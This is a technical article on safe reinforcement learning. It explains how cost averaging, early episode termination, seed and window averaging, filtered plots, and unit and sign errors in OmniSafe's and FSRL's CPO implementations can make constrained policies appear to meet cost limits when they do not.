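Tasks with fixed-length episodes avoid the bias. A round of 2,048 steps in one environment, a common setting for PPO, contains two complete 1,000-step episodes and loses the first 48 steps of a third. That wastes a little data but does not favor low-cost episodes over high-cost ones. CVPO's developers also recommend a fixed episode length for their algorithm for constrained tasks, according to instructions reproduced on the code index Ecosyste.ms. They changed their environments so that episodes end only at the step limit, partly because the estimated episode cost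 could otherwise be unstable.

### Collecting whole episodes

FSRL avoids the problem by counting episodes instead of steps. Its collector gathers a set number of episodes and stops using surplus environments as it nears that number, so it finishes every episode it starts. FSRL then divides the total cost by the number of episodes. In the example with short and long episodes, the expected result is 25.5, the true mean.

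This accuracy has drawbacks. The amount of data varies with episode length, and a task without a time limit could keep the collector running forever, so the documentation asks users to make sure there is one. The estimate can also be very noisy. By default, the trainer in FSRL collects one episode at a time, so in the example its cost estimate would be either 1 or 50, and never anything near 25.5.

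FSRL's collector records terminations and truncations separately, as correct bootstrapping requires. However, if an environment supplies no entry named "cost", the collector silently records a cost of zero for every step. Misspelling that name in a custom environment would therefore make every policy appear perfectly safe.

SafePO is closer to OmniSafe. SafePO's *Algorithms Training* describes a setting for how many steps each environment runs per round, so a round can end partway through an episode. The multiplier depends on the cost of "current episodes", but it is unclear whether these include unfinished episodes. An auditor can find out by running a task with 1,000-step episodes for 500 steps per environment and printing the cost used to update the multiplier.

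### Ending an episode at the first violation

Some environments end an episode as soon as the agent does something unsafe. If the violation costs 1, the episode cost can only be 0 or 1, and its average is the probability that an episode contains a violation. A limit of 25 then has no effect, because every policy satisfies it. A limit of 0.05 is equivalent to requiring that at least 95% of episodes be free of violations. Without early termination, the same limit is usually stricter.

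If an episode ends at the first violation, the measured cost no longer distinguishes a brief violation from a lasting one. A robot that would have moved away from a hazard immediately gets the same cost as one that would have stayed there for the rest of the episode. Suppose a policy violates the constraint in 10% of episodes. Its expected cost is 0.1 with early termination, but could be up to 100 without it, if the robot enters the hazard at the first step and remains there for all 1,000. The agent also never practices recovering from a violation. Early termination is a good model of a robot whose emergency stop ends the task, but not of one that has to keep working after a violation.

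Discounting gives late violations little weight. At γ = 0.99, a policy can violate the constraint in every episode and still meet a limit of 0.05 on discounted cost, as long as the violation comes at step 299 or later.

Counting violations per episode can hide how often they occur during training. If a violation ends the episode, an agent that violates the constraint after 10 steps has an episode cost of 1, and so does an agent that lasts 1,000 steps first. Over the same number of steps, the first agent commits 100 times as many violations. Early termination also changes the agent's incentives. If the agent usually earns positive rewards, it loses all the reward it would have earned after the violation, which acts as an additional penalty. If each step has a negative reward, the agent can benefit from violating the constraint because this prevents further negative rewards.

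An environment can also end the episode when the accumulated cost reaches 25. If each step's cost is 0 or 1, no episode can exceed the limit, whatever the policy does. The program's curves will show perfect compliance, and λ will fall toward zero unless every episode reaches the limit. The protection comes entirely from the stop, so it disappears if someone deploys the policy without the stop.

In OmniSafe, ending episodes at the first violation can reverse the selection effect. Suppose each environment gets 500 steps per round, safe episodes last 1,000 steps, and 1% of episodes end early because of a violation. Only episodes with violations can finish within a round, so the logged mean is 1 violation per episode, while the true mean is 0.01. With a limit of 0.05, PPO-Lagrangian would keep raising λ for a policy that already complies.

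## Averages over episodes, past policies and seeds

Even when every episode finishes and is logged, the program compares its cost limit with an average over dozens of episodes, often from several successive policies. Many theorems about Lagrangian methods use averages over all of training, and published results also average over separate training runs. Any of these averages can stay below a cost limit of 25 while the policy eventually used has a much higher cost.

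### Rare episodes with very high costs

A policy that incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10. This is well within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to motivate a stricter test, which averages the costs of the worst 10% of episodes (the conditional value at risk at the 10% level). They call a policy tail-safe if this tail cost is within the limit. The policy in the example fails because its tail cost is 100.

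A Lagrangian method lowers the multiplier λ for this policy exactly as it would for one with a cost of 10 in every episode, because the update depends only on the mean cost.

When costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most the entire mean, so the tail cost is at most ten times the mean. A mean limit of 25 therefore allows a tail cost of up to 250, and guaranteeing a tail cost of at most 25 would require a mean limit of 2.5.

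To measure the tail in practice, Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms for a million steps on navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a limit of 25. Three were CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. The other two were SAC-Lagrangian, which learns from stored experience, and FOCOPS, which works out an ideal constrained policy and then fits the network to it. They then ran each final policy for 100 new episodes, each with a fresh layout of goals and hazards, and always used the policy's mean action instead of a random sample. The return in the table is the total reward in an episode.

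| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
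| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

Every tail cost is 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, but eight of the nine rows also exceed the limit on mean cost. Only CPO on PointGoal1 meets the limit on average but exceeds it in the tail. In that row, the worst tenth of episodes accounts for nearly three-quarters of the mean cost.

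The constraint had probably barely taken effect in the runs with high returns. In the benchmarks in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, unconstrained TRPO had a return of 27.2 and a cost of 45.9 on PointGoal1, close to what Tetteh and Fleming report for TRPO-Lagrangian. OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 18.5 and a cost of 23.0 after ten million steps, ten times as many as Tetteh and Fleming used. Their first experiment is therefore weak evidence about the tail of a converged Lagrangian method.

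The results on PointPush1, where a robot pushes a box to a goal, are clearer examples. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, while OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. Almost all of OQ-SAC's cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. (Its tail cost is slightly more than ten times the mean, which is the maximum possible, because the mean is rounded.) Neither method earned any reward on average, so neither had found a policy that was useful apart from rare failures.

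### When the tail can be controlled

Possible remedies are to constrain the tail of the cost distribution directly or to give the agent more information about its cost so far. Tetteh and Fleming tried four such approaches in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with one run per configuration.

| Approach | What it changes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | A critic predicts future violations, and in states it considers unsafe the agent minimizes them instead of seeking reward | 13 |
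| Budget as state | The agent observes its remaining budget and receives a penalty after overspending, as in Saute RL | 4 |
| Tail-driven Lagrangian | λ responds to an estimate of the tail from the last ten training episodes | 12 |
| Quantile critic | The critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each action, and training penalizes the highest ones | 9 |

None of these approaches produced a tail-safe policy in the standardized tests on PointGoal1. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell toward zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the return was also near zero, and the tail cost during training stayed between 200 and 420.

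The tail may still be controllable on such tasks despite these failures. One version of the tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts λ using the worst 10% of ten episodes, which is a single episode and therefore a very noisy estimate. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations also accumulated over much of the episode, and the critics' discount gives the later ones little weight.

A broader comparison included four locomotion tasks, in which each step above a speed threshold incurs a cost of 1. OQ-SAC penalizes the highest predicted costs and steers exploration toward actions that might have high reward and low cost. Each table cell gives the return, then the tail cost, averaged over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

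| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
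| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. No method was tail-safe on a navigation task.

The success on locomotion does not depend on a tail constraint. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's tail penalty with a penalty on the mean, the tail cost was 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian was also tail-safe on these tasks with a stricter mean limit (10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper), though they ran each setting only once. WCSAC models the distribution of future cost as a bell curve and penalizes its upper tail, yet it had a tail cost of 180 on Hopper. OQ-SAC keeps λ fixed at a value chosen for each task, so the limit of 25 does not appear in its training objective.

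Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail could be controlled where policies could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding. Over 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and highly rewarding. A plausible reason is that a running robot can always slow down, whereas a navigating robot sometimes gets a layout with hazards on the way to its goal.

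A test with different numbers of hazards on PointGoal1 gives this explanation limited support. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. The policy trained with two hazards broke the pattern. Its return was zero and its tail cost was 116, even though 94% of its episodes were within the limit. The six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. No setting was tail-safe and each had only one training run, so the difference between locomotion and navigation could still have another cause.

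### Past policies in the logged cost

CPO's theorem bounds the expected cost of each new policy, but the average cost that OmniSafe logs is taken over 50 episodes and can include episodes from several policies. A table in OmniSafe's source code describes this value as "Average cost of the epoch", where an epoch is one round of data collection and the update that follows. The logger's documentation does say that it averages such entries over a window.

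OmniSafe's default benchmark setting is 20,000 steps per round, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. With this setting, the window contains 20 episodes from the current policy, 20 from the previous one and 10 from the one before that.

The mixture can be larger when training runs in parallel. Each process keeps its own queue of 50 episodes, and the logger averages across all the processes, which divide the 20,000 steps among themselves. Two processes therefore have a combined window of 100 episodes but still add only 20 per round, so the average covers five policies. Suppose the four earlier policies cost 10 per episode and the current one costs 60. The logged cost is

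(4 × 10 + 60) / 5 = 20

and the limit of 25 appears to be met, although the current policy costs more than twice that. With a single process, the same costs would average 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30, and the violation would be visible.

The next table shows how long the delay lasts if the cost jumps from 10 to 60 and stays there. The figures are for 1,000-step episodes and one environment per process. OmniSafe recommends the 2,048-step setting for reproducing its shorter benchmark runs.

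| Steps per round | Processes | Share of window from current policy | Logged cost after the first round at 60 | Rounds until the log exceeds 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 40% | 30 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 20% | 20 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 10% | 15 | 4 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 4% | 12 | 8 |

The delay affects training as well as the plots. In the last row, OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian would lower λ for seven rounds while the policy was far over the limit. In the example with two processes, CPO would treat the policy as 5 below the limit when it is actually 35 above. The average can also be too high. If four earlier policies each have a cost of 60 and the current one has a cost of 10, the average is 50, and λ keeps rising even though the current policy already complies.

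Averaging over a window of episodes reduces noise. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 40, the standard error is about 9 for an average of 20 episodes and 4 for an average of 100. The longer window is worthwhile when successive policies behave alike, as small updates are supposed to ensure. But its average is misleading when one update changes the cost sharply, which is when an accurate estimate matters most.

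A user can check for the problem by also logging the costs under an entry without a window. OmniSafe's logger empties such entries after every round, so this second average would cover only the current policy. Plotting both averages would show whether they differ.

### The average policy and the last policy

Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier. Theorems about them often bound the cost averaged over all the policies produced during training.

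Start with λ₁ = 0. In round k, let πₖ be a policy that maximizes J(π) − λₖJᶜ(π) exactly, and then set

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(Jᶜ(πₖ) − d))

where η > 0 is the step size. Assume that no policy's cost differs from d by more than B, that the rewards J of any two policies differ by at most R, and that some policy has a cost of at most d − ξ, with ξ > 0. Let J* be the highest reward of any policy within the limit. Then, for every number of rounds K,

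(1/K) Σₖ J(πₖ) ≥ J* − ηB²/2

(1/K) Σₖ Jᶜ(πₖ) ≤ d + R/(ηξK) + B/K

With η = 1/√K, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√K.

The second inequality follows from a bound on λ. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost in that round, so the total excess over K rounds is at most λ_{K+1}/η. If λ exceeds R/ξ, the penalty on cost outweighs any possible gain in reward, so the maximizing policy has cost below d and λ falls. Therefore λ never exceeds R/ξ + ηB, and dividing by ηK gives the inequality.

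Neither inequality limits the cost of any single policy. For example, suppose a robot can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, or a slow route with a reward of 0 and no cost. With d = 25, the fast route is better when λ is below 0.2, and the slow route is better when λ is above 0.2. If η = 0.0012, each round changes λ by 0.03. The robot takes the fast route for the first seven rounds and then alternates between the routes. After 1,000 rounds, the average cost is 25.15, which is consistent with the theorem, but the last policy has a cost of 0. If training had stopped one round earlier, the last policy would have had a cost of 50 in every episode.

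To get a policy with the average cost, a user would have to save all K policies, pick one at random before each episode and follow it for the whole episode. Half of the episodes would have a cost of about 50, so the mixture would meet the limit on expected cost but not the same limit applied to every episode.

Averaging the policies' outputs or network weights is no substitute. If one policy steers left around a hazard and another steers right, both are safe, but their average action leads straight into the hazard.

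Gradient steps on a neural network usually change a policy more gradually than exact maximization does, so real training may not alternate so sharply. Some theorems do cover the last policy, for example when the objective includes a term that favors random actions and damps the oscillation. An auditor has to check whether the theorem covers an average, a mixture or the last policy, and whether the program includes every term the proof needs.

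OmniSafe saves a single current policy at regular intervals. In each round, it collects episodes, updates the policy, writes the log and then saves, so the final saved policy has never produced a logged episode. The training function also returns the 50-episode average cost from before the last update, although its documentation describes this number as the "average episode cost in final epoch". Training episodes include random exploration too, so their cost can differ from that of the same policy when it always takes its mean action.

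For earlier rounds, a user can match each saved policy to the data it collected. For example, epoch-10.pt contains the policy that collects the new episodes for the log entry where Train/Epoch is 10. No log entry covers the policy in the last file, so a user can measure its cost only by running it for enough episodes to compute a confidence bound.

### Seeds, spreads and filtered plots

Results vary between training runs, so researchers train the same algorithm several times with different seeds, the numbers that initialize a program's random choices. The average over seeds describes the training method, but a user deploys one of the resulting policies. If five runs produce policies with costs of 5, 10, 10, 15 and 80, their average of 24 is within the limit, although the last policy's cost is more than three times the limit.

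In Tetteh and Fleming's results, PPO-Lagrangian had average tail costs of 18 on Hopper and 15 on Ant, both below the limit of 25, but at least one run on each task exceeded it. Tetteh and Fleming therefore count a method as safe only if every run passes.

Averages over seeds and past policies can also combine. Suppose four runs cost 15 per episode and the fifth jumps from 15 to 100. The five current policies then have an average cost of 32. With a 50-episode window and 20 episodes per round, OmniSafe logs 49 for the fifth run instead of 100. The average of the five logged curves is therefore 21.8, which would plot below the limit at the moment of the jump.

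A published standard deviation can show that some costs were far above the limit even when the mean is below it. In OmniSafe's benchmark table, a version of Simmer has a cost of 12.36 ± 43.39 on PointGoal2. The standard deviation of n non-negative values cannot exceed √n times their mean, so this entry must summarize at least 13 values. It probably describes individual episodes, since it cannot be the spread across the averages of five seeds. At least one of the values must be above 150, which is six times the limit, although the mean is less than half the limit.

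A small spread is not always reassuring either. The same table gives a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00 on CarButton1 for PPOEarlyTerminated, which ends an episode when its cost reaches the limit. Apparently, every test episode ended this way.

Plots can omit the highest-cost episodes. OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares algorithms by the distribution of their episode costs over ten million training steps and five seeds. According to its captions, the plots leave out data points beyond three standard deviations. Leaving these out can make a plot easier to read, but it conflicts with the purpose of this comparison, which is partly to evaluate algorithms by their maximum constraint violation.

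If a policy's episodes each have one of two costs, the filter removes all the high-cost episodes whenever they make up less than 10% of the total, however high their cost is. Tetteh and Fleming's example is at this boundary. With 90 episodes at 0 and ten at 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the costly episodes are exactly three standard deviations above the mean and remain in the plot. With nine costly episodes out of 100, the cutoff falls to about 95, so the filter removes all nine and the policy appears to incur no cost.

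The filter can even change whether the mean cost satisfies the limit. If 980 episodes have a cost of 10 and 20 have a cost of 1,000, the mean is 29.8, which violates the limit of 25. The cutoff is about 446, so the filter removes the 20 high-cost episodes and the mean falls to 10.

The filter's effect also differs between algorithms. If an algorithm's costs vary widely all the time, their standard deviation is large and most of its bad episodes stay in the plot. If it is usually steady but occasionally fails badly, the filter can remove all of its bad episodes. OmniSafe's observation that PPO-Lagrangian oscillates more than methods with a steadier multiplier may well hold without the filter, but the filtered plots cannot establish which algorithm has the worst rare episodes. That comparison needs the unfiltered episode costs from each run, with the maximum and the tail cost reported separately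 for each seed.

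## The size and direction of the policy update in CPO

In CPO, the logged cost affects training only through the current excess c, the measured cost minus the limit. A policy with an episode cost of 20 and a limit of 25 has c = −5. CPO chooses each policy update by comparing c with the update's predicted effect on cost. OmniSafe and FSRL both measure c per episode but predict the effect per time step, so the limit has little effect on the update unless the logged cost is almost exactly at the limit. OmniSafe's 2023 source code also has a sign error in the same calculation.

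These details also matter to people who don't use CPO, because later work builds on its theory. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes CPO's bounds on constraint violation as one of the central insights for designing algorithms that learn from fresh episodes.

### Where the violation bound comes from

The proof starts from an exact formula for the change in discounted cost when a new policy π′ replaces the old policy π:

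Jᶜ(π′) − Jᶜ(π) = E[ Aᶜ(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with states and actions from π′

Here Aᶜ is the cost advantage under the old policy. The expectation is a per-step average that weights earlier steps more heavily, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) turns it into a total. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so an average cost advantage of 0.01 adds 1 to the discounted cost.

A program cannot evaluate this formula in advance, because it doesn't know which states the new policy will visit. CPO uses the old policy's states instead, and Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error. They first show that the distribution of visited states shifts by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the two policies. (This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.) A shift of a given size can change the average cost advantage by at most ε times that size.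 Finally, Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance to √(D/2), where D is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Together these steps give

Jᶜ(π′) − Jᶜ(π) ≤ surrogate / (1 − γ) + 2γε√(D/2) / (1 − γ)²

where the surrogate is the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the old policy's states. CPO keeps D at or below δ and requires the current cost plus the first term on the right to be at most d. The second term is then at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², which is the excess in CPO's theorem.

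Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the permitted excess about four times as large as at γ = 0.99 for the same δ and ε.

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that in theory never exceeds the cost limit d, provided the first policy complies. It includes the error term in the constraint, so the predicted cost plus the largest possible error has to stay below d. This makes the steps very small. Suppose γ = 0.99, the policy is 5 below the limit and ε is 0.1. Even an update with no predicted effect on cost could then have a KL divergence of only about 0.000013, roughly 1/780 of the usual 0.01, which makes the step about 28 times shorter. The actual restriction would be milder because ε shrinks as the two policies get closer. They nevertheless chose larger steps and accepted a bounded violation.

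The theorem uses the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one, while OmniSafe and FSRL compute it in the opposite direction. The two values generally differ, but the bound still holds because total variation distance is the same in both directions and Pinsker's inequality applies to either divergence.

### From the bound to a computable step

A neural network has too many weights for a program to solve the constrained problem exactly. Achiam and colleagues therefore approximate it near the current policy. If x is the change in the weights, the approximate problem is

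maximize gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The vector g is the gradient of the predicted reward, and b is the gradient of the predicted cost, including the factor 1/(1 − γ). The matrix H describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. The inequality ½xᵀHx ≤ δ defines the trust region, the set of steps short enough for the approximation to be useful.

Whether the limit affects the step depends on

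B = 2δ − c²/s, where s = bᵀH⁻¹b

No step in the trust region can change the predicted cost by more than √(2δs). If B is negative, |c| is larger than this maximum change, so no permitted step can cross the limit in either direction. With one constraint, there are four possibilities.

| Current policy | B | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | Negative | Plain reward step, because every permitted step complies |
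| Below the limit | Zero or positive | Best reward step among those that comply |
| At or above the limit | Zero or positive | Best reward step that brings the predicted cost back to the limit |
| Above the limit | Negative | Largest possible reduction in cost, ignoring reward |

The solution in the two middle rows has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / μ

where ν is a price on cost and μ is a price on distance from the old policy. (OmniSafe's code calls them nu_star and lambda_star.) If the limit restricts the step, then c + bᵀx = 0. Substituting the formula for x gives

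ν = (μc + r) / s, where r = gᵀH⁻¹b

r is positive when a plain reward step would raise the cost, so the cost constraint's multiplier ν is larger when reward and safety conflict more strongly. The distance constraint gives μ = √(A/B), with A = gᵀH⁻¹g − r²/s. CPO solves for ν from scratch at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next.

The approximation can be wrong, so the program then runs a line search. It tries the full step, recalculates the predicted cost and KL divergence without the linear and quadratic approximations, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. These checks still use data from the old policy, so the program has only predicted that the new policy will comply. It measures the new policy's cost in the next round.

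OmniSafe's FOCOPS tutorial lists three sources of error in CPO: random sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the iterative method that replaces an exact inverse of H. The original CPO paper discloses all three, but not a change of units between c and b.

### An episode total against a per-step average

OmniSafe computes c from the logged episode cost. It computes b from the cost advantage times the ratio of new to old action probabilities, averaged over steps, and omits the factor 1/(1 − γ). The omission would be harmless if c were also a per-step quantity, but c is a total for a whole episode.

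If δ = 0.01, the episode cost is 20, the limit is 25 and the code calculates s = 1, then B = 2(0.01) − (20 − 25)²/1 = −24.98, and the program takes a plain reward step. The next table shows how the result changes when b is scaled up.

| Factor applied to b | s | Largest predicted change in cost | B at c = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in OmniSafe | 1 | 0.14 | −24.98 |
| 1/(1 − γ) = 100, as in the theorem | 10,000 | 14.1 | 0.0175 |
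| Episode length of 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 141 | 0.019975 |

With either factor, B is positive and the limit can affect the step. The factor of 100 is correct when c is a discounted cost. For the episode cost that OmniSafe uses, the episode length works better, at least when costs follow soon after the actions that cause them. Dividing c by the episode length has the same effect as multiplying b by it, and is easier to add to existing code. An auditor can look for this division in any implementation of CPO, including the one in OpenAI's library, which SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* lists.

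The line search has the same mismatch, so it does not correct the problem. It rejects an update if the average cost advantage rises by more than max(−c, 0). At c = −5, it accepts any rise up to 5 per step, although no step in the task can cost more than 1. On the theorem's scale, a rise of 5 per step would add 500 to the discounted cost, which can never exceed 100. The correct allowance would be 0.05 for a discounted excess of −5, or about 0.005 for an episode excess of the same size. An update that raised the average cost advantage by 0.1 would pass OmniSafe's test, although the theorem's surrogate predicts an increase of 10 in discounted cost, twice the remaining slack. When the policy is below the cost limit, only the KL test then restrains the increase in cost.

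When the policy is above the limit, the error makes the program too strict. If the policy exceeds the limit by 1 and s = 1, then B = −0.98, so the program reduces cost as fast as it can, regardless of reward. With the factor of 100, B would be 0.0199, and the program could search for a step that removes the excess and also improves reward.

The program mostly either increases reward, when the logged cost is below the limit, or reduces cost, when it is above. It trades off the two only when the logged cost is within √(2δs) of the limit, or 0.14 in the example. This range can't become very wide because, apart from sampling error, s is at most the mean square of the cost advantages. (This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since b averages each advantage times the gradient of the log-probability of its action, and H averages the products of those gradients.) Even if cost advantages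 typically had a size of 10, the range would extend only 1.4 on each side of the limit.

A switch like this can keep the average cost near the limit of 25, so a training curve that settles there is not evidence that the constrained step is working. OmniSafe's log entry "Misc/OptimCase" is better evidence because it records the type of step taken. Cases 1 and 2 are steps that weigh reward against cost, 3 and 4 are plain reward steps, and 0 is pure cost reduction. If nearly all entries are 0, 3 or 4, the program has hardly ever solved CPO's constrained optimization problem.

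The code's comments don't describe these cases reliably. The comment on case 1 calls the entire trust region infeasible, but the condition beside it selects the situation in which some permitted steps can reach the limit. The line search is also documented incorrectly, both in the 2023 source and in OmniSafe's *Second Order Algorithms*, which describes a newer version. Both give the largest permitted rise in cost as max(0, c), where c is the violation, which would let the cost of a policy already 5 over the limit rise by another 5. The 2023 code correctly uses max(−c, 0), which permits no rise in that case.

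The missing factor also affects a cutoff. When the policy is below the limit and the squared length of b is at most 0.000001, OmniSafe treats the cost gradient as zero and takes a plain reward step. The cutoff is therefore a gradient length of 0.001, or 0.1 on the theorem's scale. Restoring the factor would make the code use this shortcut less often unless the cutoff were also raised to match.

The original experiments provide some evidence that the scale of b matters in practice. For all but the simplest robot, Achiam and colleagues had to set the decay parameter of the cost advantage (lam_c in OmniSafe) below 1 to reduce the weight of distant errors. They chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. With a value of 1, the estimated cost gradient was much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps, probably because an exaggerated gradient makes a small correction appear to remove the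 whole excess when the policy is over the limit. In OmniSafe the gradient is too small relative to c, so the most dangerous errors occur below the limit instead.

### Dividing cost advantages by their standard deviation

FSRL has the same mismatch between episode cost and per-step advantages, and its default settings change the scale further. Before the update, the code normalizes the reward advantages and the cost advantages separately, subtracting each set's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

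Multiplying the reward gradient g by a positive number does not change the solution, because the same step x still maximizes gᵀx. But the cost gradient b appears in the constraint c + bᵀx ≤ 0, so dividing b by the standard deviation σ without also dividing c changes which steps satisfy the constraint.

After the division, the mean square of the cost advantages is about 1, so s is at most about 1. With δ = 0.01, a step can therefore trade off reward against cost only when the measured cost is within about 0.14 of the limit, whatever the task. FSRL adds 0.1 times the identity matrix to H for numerical stability, which makes s smaller. By default, FSRL collects one episode per round. If step costs are 0 or 1, the measured cost is then a whole number, so the first update in a round can make this trade-off only if that number equals the limit exactly.

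The scale also changes during training. If unsafe steps occur at random with probability p and have no lasting effects, σ is √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.025, σ is 0.156 and the division multiplies b by 6.4. At p = 0.0001, σ is 0.01 and the multiplier is 100. For an update that adds 0.001 to the average cost per step, or 1 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode, FSRL would predict an increase of 0.0064 at p = 0.025 and 0.1 at p = 0.0001. Both predictions are below the true increase of 1, and the second is about 16 times the first even though the updates add the same cost.

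If a batch contains no costs, all the variation in the cost advantages comes from the critic's errors, and the division enlarges these to the usual size. This does little harm in CPO because the policy is then well below the limit and the program ignores b. The scale of b also has no effect when the program only reduces cost, because doubling b doubles H⁻¹b but quadruples s, which halves the factor √(2δ/s) and leaves the step unchanged.

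OmniSafe's setting standardized_cost_adv has a misleading name, since it only subtracts the mean. In expectation, subtracting a constant does not change the gradient, because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 under any policy. A user who moved from OmniSafe to FSRL and switched on the similarly named option would therefore get a different constraint.

For a fixed episode length T, FSRL could keep the normalized advantages and still use consistent units if it divided c by σT in both the step calculation and the line search. Switching off advantage_normalization is simpler but removes only the factor σ, so FSRL would still have to divide c by T.

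### A sign error in OmniSafe's price on cost

OmniSafe's 2023 code computes ν as (μc − r)/s and sets negative results to zero. The correct formula for its problem is (μc + r)/s. The code's formula probably comes from the appendix of the CPO paper, where Achiam and colleagues solve a slightly different problem. They minimize gᵀx, and their distance constraint is xᵀHx ≤ δ. Using their solution for CPO requires replacing δ with 2δ and g with −g. Replacing g with −g reverses the sign of r.

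OmniSafe includes the factor of 2 but not the change of sign. Its loss is the negative of the predicted reward, and the code negates the gradient of this loss, so g points toward higher reward. The final line, which combines g and b into a step, is also correct for maximizing. Only the formulas for the two Lagrange multipliers, and the boundaries used to choose between those formulas, are still those for minimizing.

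A problem with two weights shows the effect. Let H be the identity matrix, g = (1, 0) and δ = 0.01, and suppose that the linear and quadratic approximations are exact. The table gives the correct step and the step from OmniSafe's formulas, before and after the line search.

| b | c | Correct step | OmniSafe before line search | OmniSafe after line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.05 | (0.122, −0.072) | (0.141, 0) | (0.046, 0) |
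| (1, 1) | 0.05 | (0.072, −0.122) | (0.141, 0) | No step |
| (−1, 1) | −0.05 | (0.141, 0) | (0.265, −0.072) | (0.136, −0.037) |
| (−1, 1) | 0.05 | (0.141, 0) | (0.315, −0.122) | (0.129, −0.050) |

In the top row, a plain reward step would raise the cost by 0.141, but the limit allows only 0.05. The correct multiplier is ν = 0.37, which turns the step away from the direction that increases cost. OmniSafe's formula gives ν = 0, so the program proposes the plain reward step. The line search then multiplies the step's length by 0.8 five times, which brings the predicted cost increase below 0.05. The shortened step gains only 38% as much reward as the correct step would.

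The second row is the most serious case. The policy is over the limit, and a step exists that would remove the excess and still increase the reward. OmniSafe again proposes a plain reward step. That step raises the cost at any length, so the line search rejects all 20 trials and the policy does not change. The log shows a yellow alert about an attempted feasible recovery, then a message that no suitable step was found. The next round starts with the same policy and can end the same way. In this case B is positive, and when reward and cost conflict, the failure occurs whenever the excess is smaller than the cost increase from a plain reward step.

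The sign error, which removes the constraint when reward and safety conflict, also adds one when they agree. When b = (−1, 1), for example, a plain reward step already lowers the cost enough, so the correct multiplier on the cost constraint is zero. OmniSafe computes a positive multiplier and proposes steps well outside the trust region. The line search shortens them, and the final update gains slightly less reward and lowers the cost more than necessary.

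The unit mismatch mostly hides this error. The formula for ν matters only in cases 1 and 2, which require the logged cost to be within √(2δs) of the limit. With s = 1, this range is 0.14 on each side. If a programmer fixed only the units, by multiplying b by 100, the range would grow to 14.1. The two errors should be fixed together, because the program would otherwise use the wrong ν in many ordinary updates, and a policy as much as 14 over the limit could get stuck there.

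Ji and colleagues checked OmniSafe by comparing its results with published ones, a method that could easily miss both errors. A program that switches between increasing reward and reducing cost can produce similar average curves, and the line search prevents many of the wrong steps from raising the predicted cost. The two-weight problem is a more direct test because its correct answer is known.

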